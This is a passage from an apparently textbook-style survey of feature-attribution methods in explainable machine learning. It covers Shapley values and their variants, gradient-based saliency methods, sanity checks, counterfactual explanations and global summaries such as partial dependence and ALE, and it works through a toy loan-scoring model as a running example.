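Low debt is now the most important feature, ahead of the job. Postcode gets as much credit as the job, even though the formula ignores postcode. The dummy axiom still holds because postcode changes v, and *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) points out that the axiom applies to v, not to the formula.

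The person explaining a prediction can also choose the baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that someone explaining a loan refusal could use a baseline that matches the applicant on every feature the applicant cannot change, so that only changeable features get credit. For the applicant who scores 0.8, a baseline with a steady job and high debt gives the job a credit of 0 and low debt a credit of 0.3.

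### Marginal or conditional

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that SHAP's software, which uses a marginal average, was right and its original definition, which uses a conditional one, was wrong. They treat the model as a mechanism whose inputs cause its output. To find an input's effect, one sets it to a value and leaves the other inputs at their usual distribution, which gives the marginal average. The causal relations among jobs, debts and postcodes don't matter, because changing a number in the software does not change anyone's job. To show the fault in the conditional definition, they use a model that returns x1 and ignores a second feature that always equals x1. Conditional Shapley values still credit the second feature.

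Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression. Seven of its ten features had no influence on the output but still received non-zero conditional attributions. Sparse data also distort conditional averages. If no other patient shares any of a patient's exact measurements, revealing any one feature leaves only that patient's record to average. The first feature in each order therefore gets all the credit, and all ten receive equal attributions. Averaging over patients with similar measurements avoids this, but the attributions then depend on how similar the patients must be.

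Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, instead regard conditional averages as the true target and warn that assuming independence can produce very wrong explanations, even for a simple linear model. The problem is that marginal averages include off-distribution inputs. In the bank's records everyone with a job has the postcode, but the marginal calculation also includes people with a job and a different postcode. The loan formula gives sensible scores for such people, but a model trained without examples of them might not, and its errors would affect the explanation of an ordinary applicant's score. A dishonest developer can exploit this by making a model behave well only on such unrealistic inputs.

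Suppose that a second bank's model uses the same formula with postcode in place of job. Both models give the same score to every applicant in the records, so their conditional attributions are identical. Their marginal attributions differ, and the second model's are 0 for job and 0.225 for postcode. An engineer who has to verify that postcode has no influence therefore needs the marginal version. Someone worried about discrimination could reply that the two models treat the residents of that postcode the same way, and that conditional attributions rightly flag both.

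In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) conclude that the choice depends on the purpose. In their first experiment, a model predicted loan defaults on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, one by one, with their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking. This result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal attribution is exactly the change that such a replacement causes. But an applicant to that lender would also want to know how much each change would lower the predicted risk.

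In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues tested how well attributions identify the genes that determine a drug response, rather than just the genes the model uses. They took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model was a Lasso regression, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional attributions ranked more of the true genes near the top than marginal attributions did, because they spread credit across each group. They also tried Elastic Net, a form of regression that spreads its weights across correlated genes. Marginal attributions then recovered more of the true genes than they had with Lasso, so changing the model can provide some of the same benefit as changing the value function.

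They still recommend being true to the model in most applications. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that this separates the model from the setting where people use it, which is unhelpful for judging the model's effect on real populations.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third option that uses the real-world causal relations among the features. If a steady job causes people to move to the postcode, then setting the postcode gives no information about the job, and postcode gets zero. If living in the postcode causes people to get steady jobs, postcode gets the same 0.108 as in the conditional case. The bank would have to know which is true, and it cannot tell from its records alone because the two features always match.

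### The criticism by Kumar and colleagues

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between marginal and conditional values a "catch-22", because marginal values rely on off-distribution inputs and conditional values require a separate model of how the features are related. They add that conditional values depend on which features the analyst lists. If the bank adds postcode to its list, the job's credit falls from 0.225 to 0.108 and low debt's rises from 0.125 to 0.133. Even the combined credit for job and postcode, 0.217, differs from the job's original 0.225. Two fairness audits of the same model could therefore disagree just because one included a redundant column.

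Their second argument applies even when the features are independent. Shapley values work well for a model that adds up separate effects, because each attribution is then the feature's coefficient times its distance from the average. For other models, sharing interactions equally can hide what matters. If a model multiplies independent features whose averages are all zero, the expected output is zero until every feature is known, so each feature gets an equal share of the final product. Two inputs of 10 and 0.1 would each get 0.5, half their product. They trace this to the additivity axiom, which game theorists have described as mathematically convenient but less innocuous than the others.

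Kumar and colleagues also consider what people want from an explanation. People usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and SHAP implicitly compares a prediction with the average prediction. In the loan model that average is 0.45, which no applicant can score, so the attributions for average data explain the difference from an impossible outcome. An applicant might also want to know how to improve a score, and a Shapley value cannot be read as an answer to that. Kumar and colleagues use a model that computes 2 − (x − 1)², where x has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. At x = 1 the attribution is 2, which might encourage someone to raise x further, but the output is already at its maximum. In the loan model, low debt gets an attribution of 0.125 with average data, but losing it would lower the applicant's score by 0.3.

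*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) takes a logic-based approach and proves that exact Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one.

Chen and colleagues, writing partly in reply, accept that the two value functions disagree but deny that this is a flaw in Shapley values, since each function answers a different question. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) adds that many other explanation methods face the same choice whenever features are correlated. Both replies are convincing on the choice of value function, provided that the analyst states which one the software used. Neither resolves the objection about multiplied features, which arises even when features are uncorrelated. *WeightedSHAP* (2022) accepts that the economic axioms do not carry over naturally to attribution. It notes that doubling every Shapley value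 would violate the efficiency axiom without changing the ranking, so a user who only wants a ranking does not need that axiom.

### Interactions

One response to the problem of hidden interactions is to report them separately. Lundberg and colleagues define a SHAP interaction value for each pair of features:

Φ_ij = Σ [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 2)! / (2 · (M − 1)!) ] · [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ]

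The sum runs over subsets S that contain neither i nor j. The second bracket measures how much more the two features contribute jointly than separately. Each feature receives half of the pair's total interaction. A feature's main effect is its Shapley value minus its share of its interactions with all other features.

With the all-zero baseline, the bracket for job and low debt is 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.2. Half of this, 0.1, goes to each feature, which leaves main effects of 0.3 for the job and 0.1 for low debt. These are the coefficients in the loan formula. With average data, the interaction is 0.8 − 0.65 − 0.55 + 0.45 = 0.05, and the main effects are 0.20 and 0.10. The choice of value function therefore affects the interactions too.

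This definition builds on an index that Grabisch and Roubens published in 1999. *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains that they extended the Shapley value to groups of features mainly by giving up the efficiency axiom. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) objects that without efficiency the index can exaggerate interactions or give them the wrong sign. For example, if three features together add 1 but any two alone add nothing, the older index gives each of the three pairs 1/2, a total of 1.5. The Shapley-Taylor index restores efficiency and gives each pair 1/3.

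*Faith-Shap* (2022) instead chooses the main effects and interactions that together best approximate v over all subsets, and proves that only one such index satisfies the interaction versions of the four axioms. All of these indices agree on the loan model, whose only interaction is between two features. They differ when an explanation limited to pairs has to account for interactions among three or more features.

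### KernelSHAP

Direct use of the Shapley formula requires a value for each of 2^n subsets, a number that doubles with every added feature. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, works from a sample of subsets and can explain any model. It fits a linear surrogate, as LIME does, but weights each subset by

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

Here k is the number of known features and C(M, k) is the number of subsets of that size. LIME gives the most weight to versions close to the original input. KernelSHAP gives the most weight to subsets with very few or nearly all features known, and much less to those in between. With ten features, a subset with one or nine known features has 70 times the weight of a subset with five. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or M, which forces the surrogate to match the starting value and the actual prediction exactly.

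With these weights, the regression on all subsets returns the Shapley values. In the loan model with the all-zero baseline, each of the six subsets of one or two features has a weight of 1/3. Knowing only the job raises the score by 0.3, and knowing everything except the job leaves it 0.5 short of 0.8. The squared error is smallest when the job's value is 0.40, halfway between 0.3 and 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.20 for low debt and 0 for postcode.

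In practice, the software draws a sample of subsets, fills in the missing features from background records, averages the model's outputs for each subset and fits the regression. The number of model runs is roughly the number of subsets times the number of background records. As in LIME, a different sample can give a different answer. Using all subsets of M features takes computing time that grows as 2^M + M³, where the M³ term is for solving the regression.

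### TreeSHAP

Lundberg and colleagues found a much faster method for decision trees and for models that add up many trees. To compute v(S) for one tree, an algorithm starts at the top and follows the applicant's branch at each split on a known feature. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training records that took it. Suppose a tree for the loan model splits on job and then on debt. If only low debt is known, the algorithm follows both job branches and averages 0.3 and 0.8 to get 0.55.

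Repeating this for every subset of M features takes time proportional to T·L·2^M for T trees with up to L leaves (end points) each. TreeSHAP instead sends all subsets down the tree together and records what proportion of them reaches each leaf. It keeps separate totals for subsets of different sizes because the Shapley formula weights them differently. This reduces the time to T·L·D², where D is the depth of the deepest tree. In its developers' test, TreeSHAP took 0.08 seconds to explain a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 features. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduces the D² to D.

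TreeSHAP computes the Shapley values of its own value function exactly, so repeated runs give the same result. However, that value function only partly matches the conditional average. The tree above records how often people with jobs have low debt, but not how often people with low debt have jobs. It contains no information about postcode, so postcode gets a value of zero even if it always matches the job. The SHAP software has since added a marginal version, and according to Janzing and colleagues, the software had switched to it by November 2019. An explanation labelled "TreeSHAP" may therefore use either value function.

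### When exact computation is intractable

*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) notes that computing Shapley values is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) shows that if features are assumed to be independent, exact computation is efficient for several popular classifiers but remains intractable for other common ones.

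Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) compare how hard the value functions are to compute in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*. For decision trees, linear regression and models that sum the outputs of trees, baseline and marginal attributions can be computed in polynomial time, even for some data distributions with dependent features. Conditional attributions for the same models are NP-hard to compute when the distribution consists of the records in a data set. A bank that prefers conditional attributions therefore has to accept an approximation in many cases where it could compute marginal ones exactly.

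All three versions can be efficient to compute when the model sums its trees' scores, but they become intractable when the trees vote and the model returns only the winning class. For neural networks, even baseline attributions are intractable in the settings that Marzouk and colleagues studied. These results concern the worst case, so an algorithm can still succeed on a particular network.

### Advances in 2026

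*Verified SHAP* (2026) presents such an algorithm, VeriSHAP. It computes a neural network's marginal attributions exactly or returns lower and upper bounds that provably contain the true value. A reviewer can ask for bounds within, say, 1% of the network's output. A single run of KernelSHAP is much faster but doesn't indicate its error. To measure how much its results vary, the researchers repeated it 100 times on three data sets, which took between 123 and 351 seconds at the largest sample sizes they could run. Some VeriSHAP calculations ran out of memory or reached the ten-minute time limit.

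Other researchers have improved the sampling methods. The 2026 paper *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* groups these methods by whether they converge to the true values as the sample grows. It places KernelSHAP, LeverageSHAP and PolySHAP among those that reach the true values once the sample includes every subset. LeverageSHAP keeps KernelSHAP's linear regression, while PolySHAP uses a polynomial one. Another approach fits a simpler model, such as a set of trees, to v and computes that model's Shapley values exactly. This can be accurate with few samples, but if v does not have the form of the simpler model, some error may remain however many samples the user draws.

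Exact methods are also spreading to more types of model. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists algorithms for trees, linear models, Gaussian processes and graph neural networks, among others. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) covers product-kernel models, which compare an input with stored examples by multiplying one similarity score per feature. It explained a prediction with 5,000 features in 0.3 seconds on an ordinary processor, with a certified error of at most one millionth. The previous exact method took 79.4 seconds for 1,000 features and did not finish within five minutes for 2,000. In this benchmark, both methods gave each missing feature a similarity score of 1, as if it matched every stored example perfectly. That value function needs no background data, but its attributions measure something different from the marginal ones that KernelSHAP estimates.

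## Gradient maps, counterfactuals and whole-model summaries

LIME and KernelSHAP need only a model's outputs, but they have to run the model many times on altered inputs. If the model is a neural network and its internals are accessible, an explanation can use its gradients instead, which takes much less computation when the input is an image with thousands of pixels. Two other families of methods are counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would reverse a decision, and global summaries, which describe a feature's effect across a whole data set.

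### Plain gradients

A gradient measures how fast the model's output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Gradients exist only where the model is differentiable, as neural networks are at almost every input. A single backward pass through the network, the procedure also used in training, gives the gradients for all features at once. For images, the result is a saliency map, a picture that shows how strongly each pixel affects the output. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented such maps for image classifiers and used them as a starting point for outlining objects.

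The loan formula also accepts values between 0 and 1, so it has a slope for each feature. For the applicant who scores 0.8, the slope is 0.3 + 0.2·x2 = 0.5 for the job, 0.1 + 0.2·x1 = 0.3 for low debt and 0 for postcode. LIME's weights approached the same figures as its kernel narrowed. The slopes correctly describe the effect of small changes, but they do not divide up the score. The job and low-debt slopes each include the full interaction of 0.2, so the slopes add up to 0.8, although the applicant scores only 0.6 more than someone with none of the features.

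Slopes can also miss an important feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a tiny network that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, even though x is the only reason the output is 1.

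### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, Integrated Gradients, averages the slopes along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i ] dα

α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average slope for feature i along that line, and the formula multiplies it by the feature's change from baseline to input. In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the change is 2, so x gets the full credit of 1.

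For the loan applicant and an all-zero baseline, the job's slope along the line is 0.3 + 0.2α, which averages 0.4. The slope for low debt is 0.1 + 0.2α, which averages 0.2, and postcode gets 0. The sum is 0.6, exactly the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's. This property is called completeness:

Σ IG_i(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line, which takes between 20 and 300 gradient calculations.

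These are also the applicant's Shapley values for the same baseline, but the two methods can disagree. For example, they disagree for a model that returns the smaller of its two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one all along the line from the baseline to the input, while the Shapley value gives each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

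They also prove that, among methods that add up slopes along a single path, Integrated Gradients is the only one that treats interchangeable features alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cautions that such proofs still depend on assumptions, because they fix the class of methods in advance. The user also has to choose the baseline, and any feature with the same value in the input and the baseline gets zero credit, as black pixels do when the baseline is a black image.

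### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed dividing the output itself among the pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it back one layer at a time. Each neuron j hands its relevance R_j to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to their contributions:

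R_i = Σ_j [ z_ij / (Σ_k z_kj + ε · sign(Σ_k z_kj)) ] · R_j

In this rule, z_ij is neuron i's activation times the weight of its connection to j, and ε keeps the denominator away from zero. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) describes the guiding principle as conservation, meaning no relevance appears or disappears between layers.

LRP needs every weight and activation in the network, and the user must choose a rule for each type of layer. The choice can change the attributions. Suppose the loan model is a network with a hidden neuron that computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), which equals x1·x2 for yes/no features. For the applicant who scores 0.8, the neuron adds 0.2 to the score, and its inputs are 1 from the job, 1 from low debt and −1 from the constant. If the rule treats the constant as an input, it assigns 0.2 to each feature and −0.2 to the constant, which brings the totals to 0.5 for the job and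 0.3 for low debt. If the rule counts only the features, each gets 0.1 from the neuron, and the totals are 0.4 and 0.2. Both versions account for the whole 0.8 once the constants' shares are included.

*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) uses a linear model to show how LRP differs from a gradient. LRP gives each feature its weight times its value, while a gradient-based method uses the weight alone. An applicant with no job would therefore get a relevance of zero for employment, because it contributed nothing to the model's score, but a positive slope, because having a job would raise that score.

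Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different attributions to two networks that produce identical outputs for every input. Critics found the same fault in Deep SHAP. If a bank retrained its model, the explanations could change even though the model's behaviour had not.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid that shows where in the image the filter found its pattern. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work with the last convolutional layer, because its maps capture high-level patterns such as parts of objects but still record their location. For a class c with score y^c, the method calculates a weight for each feature map A^k and then adds up the weighted maps:

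α_k = (1/Z) · Σ_ij ∂y^c / ∂A^k_ij

heatmap = ReLU( Σ_k α_k · A^k )

The weight α_k is the average slope of the class score over all Z cells of the map. The final ReLU removes negative values, so the heatmap shows only evidence in favour of the class. The heatmap is coarse, with 14 × 14 cells for the older networks VGG and AlexNet. Computing it takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether the heatmaps could locate objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They drew a box around the largest bright region and counted how often the box failed to match the object. For VGG-16, the top-1 localisation error was 56.5% for Grad-CAM and 61.1% for plain gradients. But a network can also use an object's surroundings, so a heatmap that lands on the object does not necessarily show what the network used.

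To add fine detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the heatmap by a map from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the backward pass. They called the combination Guided Grad-CAM. On its own, Guided Backpropagation produced nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog" in a photograph of both animals.

| Method | Needs from the model | Returns |
|---|---|---|
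| Plain gradient | Slopes at the input | One slope per feature, with no fixed total |
| Integrated Gradients | Slopes at many points between a baseline and the input | One signed score per feature, adding up to f(x) − f(x′) |
| LRP | All weights and activations, and a rule for each layer type | One signed score per feature, adding up to about f(x) with the constants' shares |
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps from a convolutional layer, and slopes of the class score there | A coarse heatmap of positive evidence, with no fixed total |

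### The randomisation tests

A map can look convincing because it traces the outlines in the photograph, which an edge detector can do without any model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) therefore tested whether maps depend on what the model has learned. In the model randomisation test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. In the data randomisation test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of one trained on the correct labels. If a method's maps hardly change in these tests, the method cannot help anyone debug the model.

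Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input gave mixed results. Their maps of a bird photograph still showed the bird's shape after several blocks of the network had random weights, but the signs of the scores changed so much that the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately.

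The bird remains visible even when the slopes are random because both methods multiply the slopes by pixel values. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) confirmed this effect in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* and found that conclusions from images do not transfer directly to text.

### Disputes over the tests

The first dispute was about how to measure similarity. In an earlier workshop paper (2018), Adebayo and colleagues had reported that Integrated Gradients maps barely changed on MNIST handwritten digits. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* that the analysis ignored signs and included the black background. Nearly 80% of the pixels of a typical MNIST image are black, and with a black baseline Integrated Gradients assigns them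 zero for any network, which inflates the correlation. The correlation fell to zero when signs were included, and levelled off at about 0.4 when signs were ignored but black pixels were left out, which is what two random maps multiplied by the same image would produce.

This rebuts the criticism that Integrated Gradients scores do not depend on the model. It does not help a viewer who sees only a digit-shaped picture. Sundararajan and Taly agree that visualisation needs more work, and they do not claim to have shown that the method is trustworthy.

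Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail the original test because of the images used. If an image contains only a digit on a black background, highlighting the digit may be right for both a trained network and a random one. They built tasks in which the right answers differ, for example by pairing a photograph of an espresso with one of a baboon and training a network to name only the drink. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test because it highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one. Failing the original test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first appeared.

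Passing the randomisation test is weak evidence as well. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that pure noise gets a nearly ideal score, because two unrelated noisy maps have little in common. They also show that random weights in the top layers leave much of a network's behaviour intact, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. Lower layers still ignore plain areas such as grass or water, and some networks have skip connections that carry signals around the random layer. When they blurred the image regions that each method ranked highest, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP identified influential regions better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients did, which nearly reverses the randomisation ranking. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has any effect on a map,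 not to rank methods that pass.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two fixes. One averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing. Gradient-based methods scored worse under this version, but the gaps between methods narrowed only a little, with the largest difference in similarity falling from about 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 for another network, ResNet-18. The other randomises the whole network and measures whether the map becomes more complex, so it needs no similarity score. None of the ten methods they tested this way was consistently best across tasks.

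Researchers still disagree about why some methods fail. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) blames changes to the backward pass, which can make the signal converge to much the same pattern whatever the later layers contain. Methods that use true gradients avoid this problem. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) instead interprets maps made with a modified backward pass as showing the input information that the network used. Under this interpretation, the maps have some value, but they are not feature attributions because they do not show how much each pixel counted.

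The original test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image model, found little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and concluded that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. If Binder and colleagues are right, the result shows only that the maps depend on the model's weights.

### Counterfactual explanations

A rejected applicant may care less about how the score divides up than about what would have led to approval. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose answering with the closest alternative input that gets the desired result. For an input x and a desired output y, they look for the counterfactual c that minimises

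λ · (f(c) − y)² + d(x, c)

The first term penalises outputs far from y, and d(x, c) measures how much the input has to change. They raise λ, the weight on the first term, until the output is close enough to y. Their preferred distance divides each feature's change by that feature's typical spread in the data, then adds up the results, so that a change of one euro does not count as much as a change of one year.

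An applicant with low debt but no steady job scores 0.3. Here f is the bank's decision (1 for approve, 0 for decline) and d is the number of features that change. Leaving the application unchanged gives a loss of λ. Getting a steady job raises the score to 0.8 and gives a loss of 1, because one feature changes. Once λ exceeds 1, the method returns "you would have been approved if you had had a steady job". Anyone can check this by running the model once, whereas a feature attribution is much harder to check.

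The result depends on how the user sets up the search. If f is the score and y is the threshold of 0.45, the formula also penalises scores above 0.45. For λ above 100, the best answer is then one in which the applicant gains a steady job but loses low debt, because this scores 0.5, which is closer to 0.45 than the 0.8 for having both. If the search also treats the features as continuous, it returns a value of 0.3 for the steady-job feature, which gives a score of exactly 0.45.

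The last answer is implausible, because no such applicant exists. Restricting the search to yes/no values would fix this case, but combinations of features can also be impossible, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years of work experience. Images raise the same problem, since a change too small to see may reverse a classification. The search then returns an adversarial input, which may be true of the model but isn't useful to a person.

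A plausible counterfactual may still not be actionable, meaning that the person cannot carry it out. A pensioner cannot easily get a steady job, and nobody can become younger. The search can hold such features fixed, but it may then find no counterfactual. In the loan model, for example, changing debt or postcode cannot get an applicant without a job approved. Changing one feature can also change another, as when an applicant moves house to take a job and so changes postcode. The bank may also have retrained its model by the time the applicant returns.

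A decision often has several possible counterfactuals. Suppose the bank lowers its threshold to 0.25. An applicant with no job and high debt scores 0.2 and could get approval either by finding a job, which raises the score to 0.5, or by reducing debt, which raises it to 0.3. Each requires one change, so the two counterfactuals are equally distant. If the bank reports only one, the applicant could end up pursuing the harder change, and the bank could choose the one that makes it look best. Reporting several avoids this but makes the explanation longer.

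The choice also depends on the reader's aim. Wachter and colleagues, writing with European data-protection law in mind, want counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it or change future ones. For someone contesting a refusal, an unchangeable feature may be the most important to report, because it could reveal discrimination.

### Permutation importance

Gradients and counterfactuals explain single cases, but a reviewer may want to know which features matter across all applicants. Permutation importance randomly shuffles one feature's values across records and measures how much the model's performance drops.

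Suppose half of the bank's past applicants had steady jobs, half had low debt, the two were independent, and the model's decision was right for everyone. Shuffling the job column gives about half of the applicants a different value, which reverses their decisions. Accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, so the job's importance is 0.5. Low debt and postcode both get 0 because neither affects any decision. Low debt would get a positive figure if the reviewer measured error in the score instead of accuracy.

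Correlated features distort these figures. Suppose again that postcode matches job in every record, and that the bank retrains its model, which now approves anyone with a job or the postcode. Its decision on every record stays the same. When the reviewer shuffles the job column, people with the postcode are still approved, and the model errs only on people without the postcode whom the shuffle gives a job. They are a quarter of all applicants, so the importance of job falls to 0.25, and that of postcode is also 0.25. The calculation also relies on off-distribution inputs, namely people with a job but without the postcode.

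The reviewer could avoid such inputs by shuffling jobs only among applicants with the same postcode. But they all have the same job status, so shuffling would change nothing and the job's importance would be 0, even in the original model, where job status alone determines the output. This is an extreme case of a general problem. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns that marginal and conditional measures of importance often differ drastically when features are highly correlated, and that both have serious shortcomings.

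### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

Permutation importance gives a single number and doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output. A partial dependence plot does. It sets feature j to a value z in every record, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for a range of values:

PD_j(z) = (1/n) · Σ_i f(z, x_i,−j)

Here n is the number of records, and x_i,−j is record i's values for every feature except j. With independent features, the loan model's curves rise by 0.4 for the job and 0.2 for low debt, the same figures that LIME gave with equal weights. Like LIME's figures, the curves do not show the interaction between the two features.

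Apley (2016) points out in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* that these plots become unreliable when features are correlated, because they use the model's outputs far outside the training data. Averaging only the records whose real value is near z avoids this extrapolation, but it mixes in the effects of correlated features. If postcode matched job, such a plot would show a rise of 0.4 for postcode, even though the loan formula does not use postcode.

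Apley's alternative, accumulated local effects (ALE), divides the feature's range into intervals with boundaries q_0, q_1, q_2 and so on. For each record in an interval, it moves the feature from the lower boundary to the upper one, keeps everything else fixed and records the change in output. It averages these changes within each interval and adds them up from left to right:

ALE_j(z) = Σ_k (1/n_k) · Σ_i [ f(q_k, x_i,−j) − f(q_(k−1), x_i,−j) ] − constant

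The first sum covers the intervals up to z, the second covers the n_k records in interval k, and the constant makes the curve average zero. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), which predicts several types of outcome with rules, uses 20 quantile-based intervals, so each holds about the same number of records. ALE needs two model runs per record, while partial dependence needs one per record for every point on the curve.

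A continuous version of the loan model shows the difference. Let x1 be the share of the past year that an applicant spent in steady work and x2 the share of income left after debt payments. Suppose x1 and x2 are equal in every record and spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that training has added the term 0.6·(x1 − x2)² to the formula. The term is zero for every past applicant, so no accuracy test on the records would reveal it.

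The partial dependence curve for steady work now falls until x1 reaches about 0.17, then rises. The falling part suggests that a little more work lowers the score, which is false for every applicant on file. The distortion comes entirely from imaginary applicants, such as someone who worked all year and has no income left. The ALE curve rises throughout, with a slope that grows from 0.3 to 0.5, because the extra term's effects cancel out within each interval.

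Correlation still limits what ALE can show. Each part of the curve describes only the applicants in that interval, so the rise from 0 to 1 is not the gain any one person would get by going from no work to a full year. Wide intervals bring back some off-distribution inputs, and narrow ones leave few records to average. A yes/no feature, such as the original steady-job feature, has only one step, from no to yes. If postcode always matches job, ALE has to change job while keeping postcode fixed, so it uses the same unrealistic applicants as partial dependence.

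## How feature attributions mislead

Feature attributions can mislead even when the software computes them exactly. Two methods can rank the same applicant's features differently, and many attributions depend partly on the model's scores for inputs that never occur. An attribution can also credit a feature that has no relation to the outcome, or fail to show how the model would respond to a small change in the input.

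### Methods that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, and looked instead at the top features, their order and their signs.

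Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures of agreement between two explanations.

| Measure | What it calculates |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that appear in both explanations |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both at the same rank |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both with the same sign |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that appear in both with the same rank and sign |
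| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orderings of a chosen set of features, from −1 to 1 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order |

They then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods: plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The data were COMPAS records of 4,937 defendants, the German Credit dataset, news sentences and photographs. They raised the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, so variation between reruns is unlikely to account for the results.

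For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that they ranked the features in partly reversed order. On the news sentences, rank agreement for the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. On the photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored the same superpixels, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

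Feature agreement was somewhat higher on the COMPAS data, but this is weak evidence that the methods agree, because the comparison used the top five of only seven features. Two random sets of five would share 71% of their features on average.

Some disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. For example, the loan applicant with a steady job and high debt scores 0.5. The slope for low debt is 0.3, because reducing the debt would raise the score. SHAP with the all-zero baseline gives the same feature an attribution of 0, because the baseline also has high debt. SHAP with average data gives it −0.125, because high debt lowers this applicant's score compared with the average. All three figures are correct, but a reviewer who compares the first with the last sees opposite signs for the same feature.

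The results for the gradient methods fit this account. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which both measure slopes, agreed strongly with each other. So did Integrated Gradients and gradients multiplied by the input, which both measure contributions. Methods from different pairs disagreed. But the difference in what the methods measure may not be the only cause of disagreement. Krishna and colleagues found that disagreement was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, and suggest that complex models are harder for any method to describe correctly.

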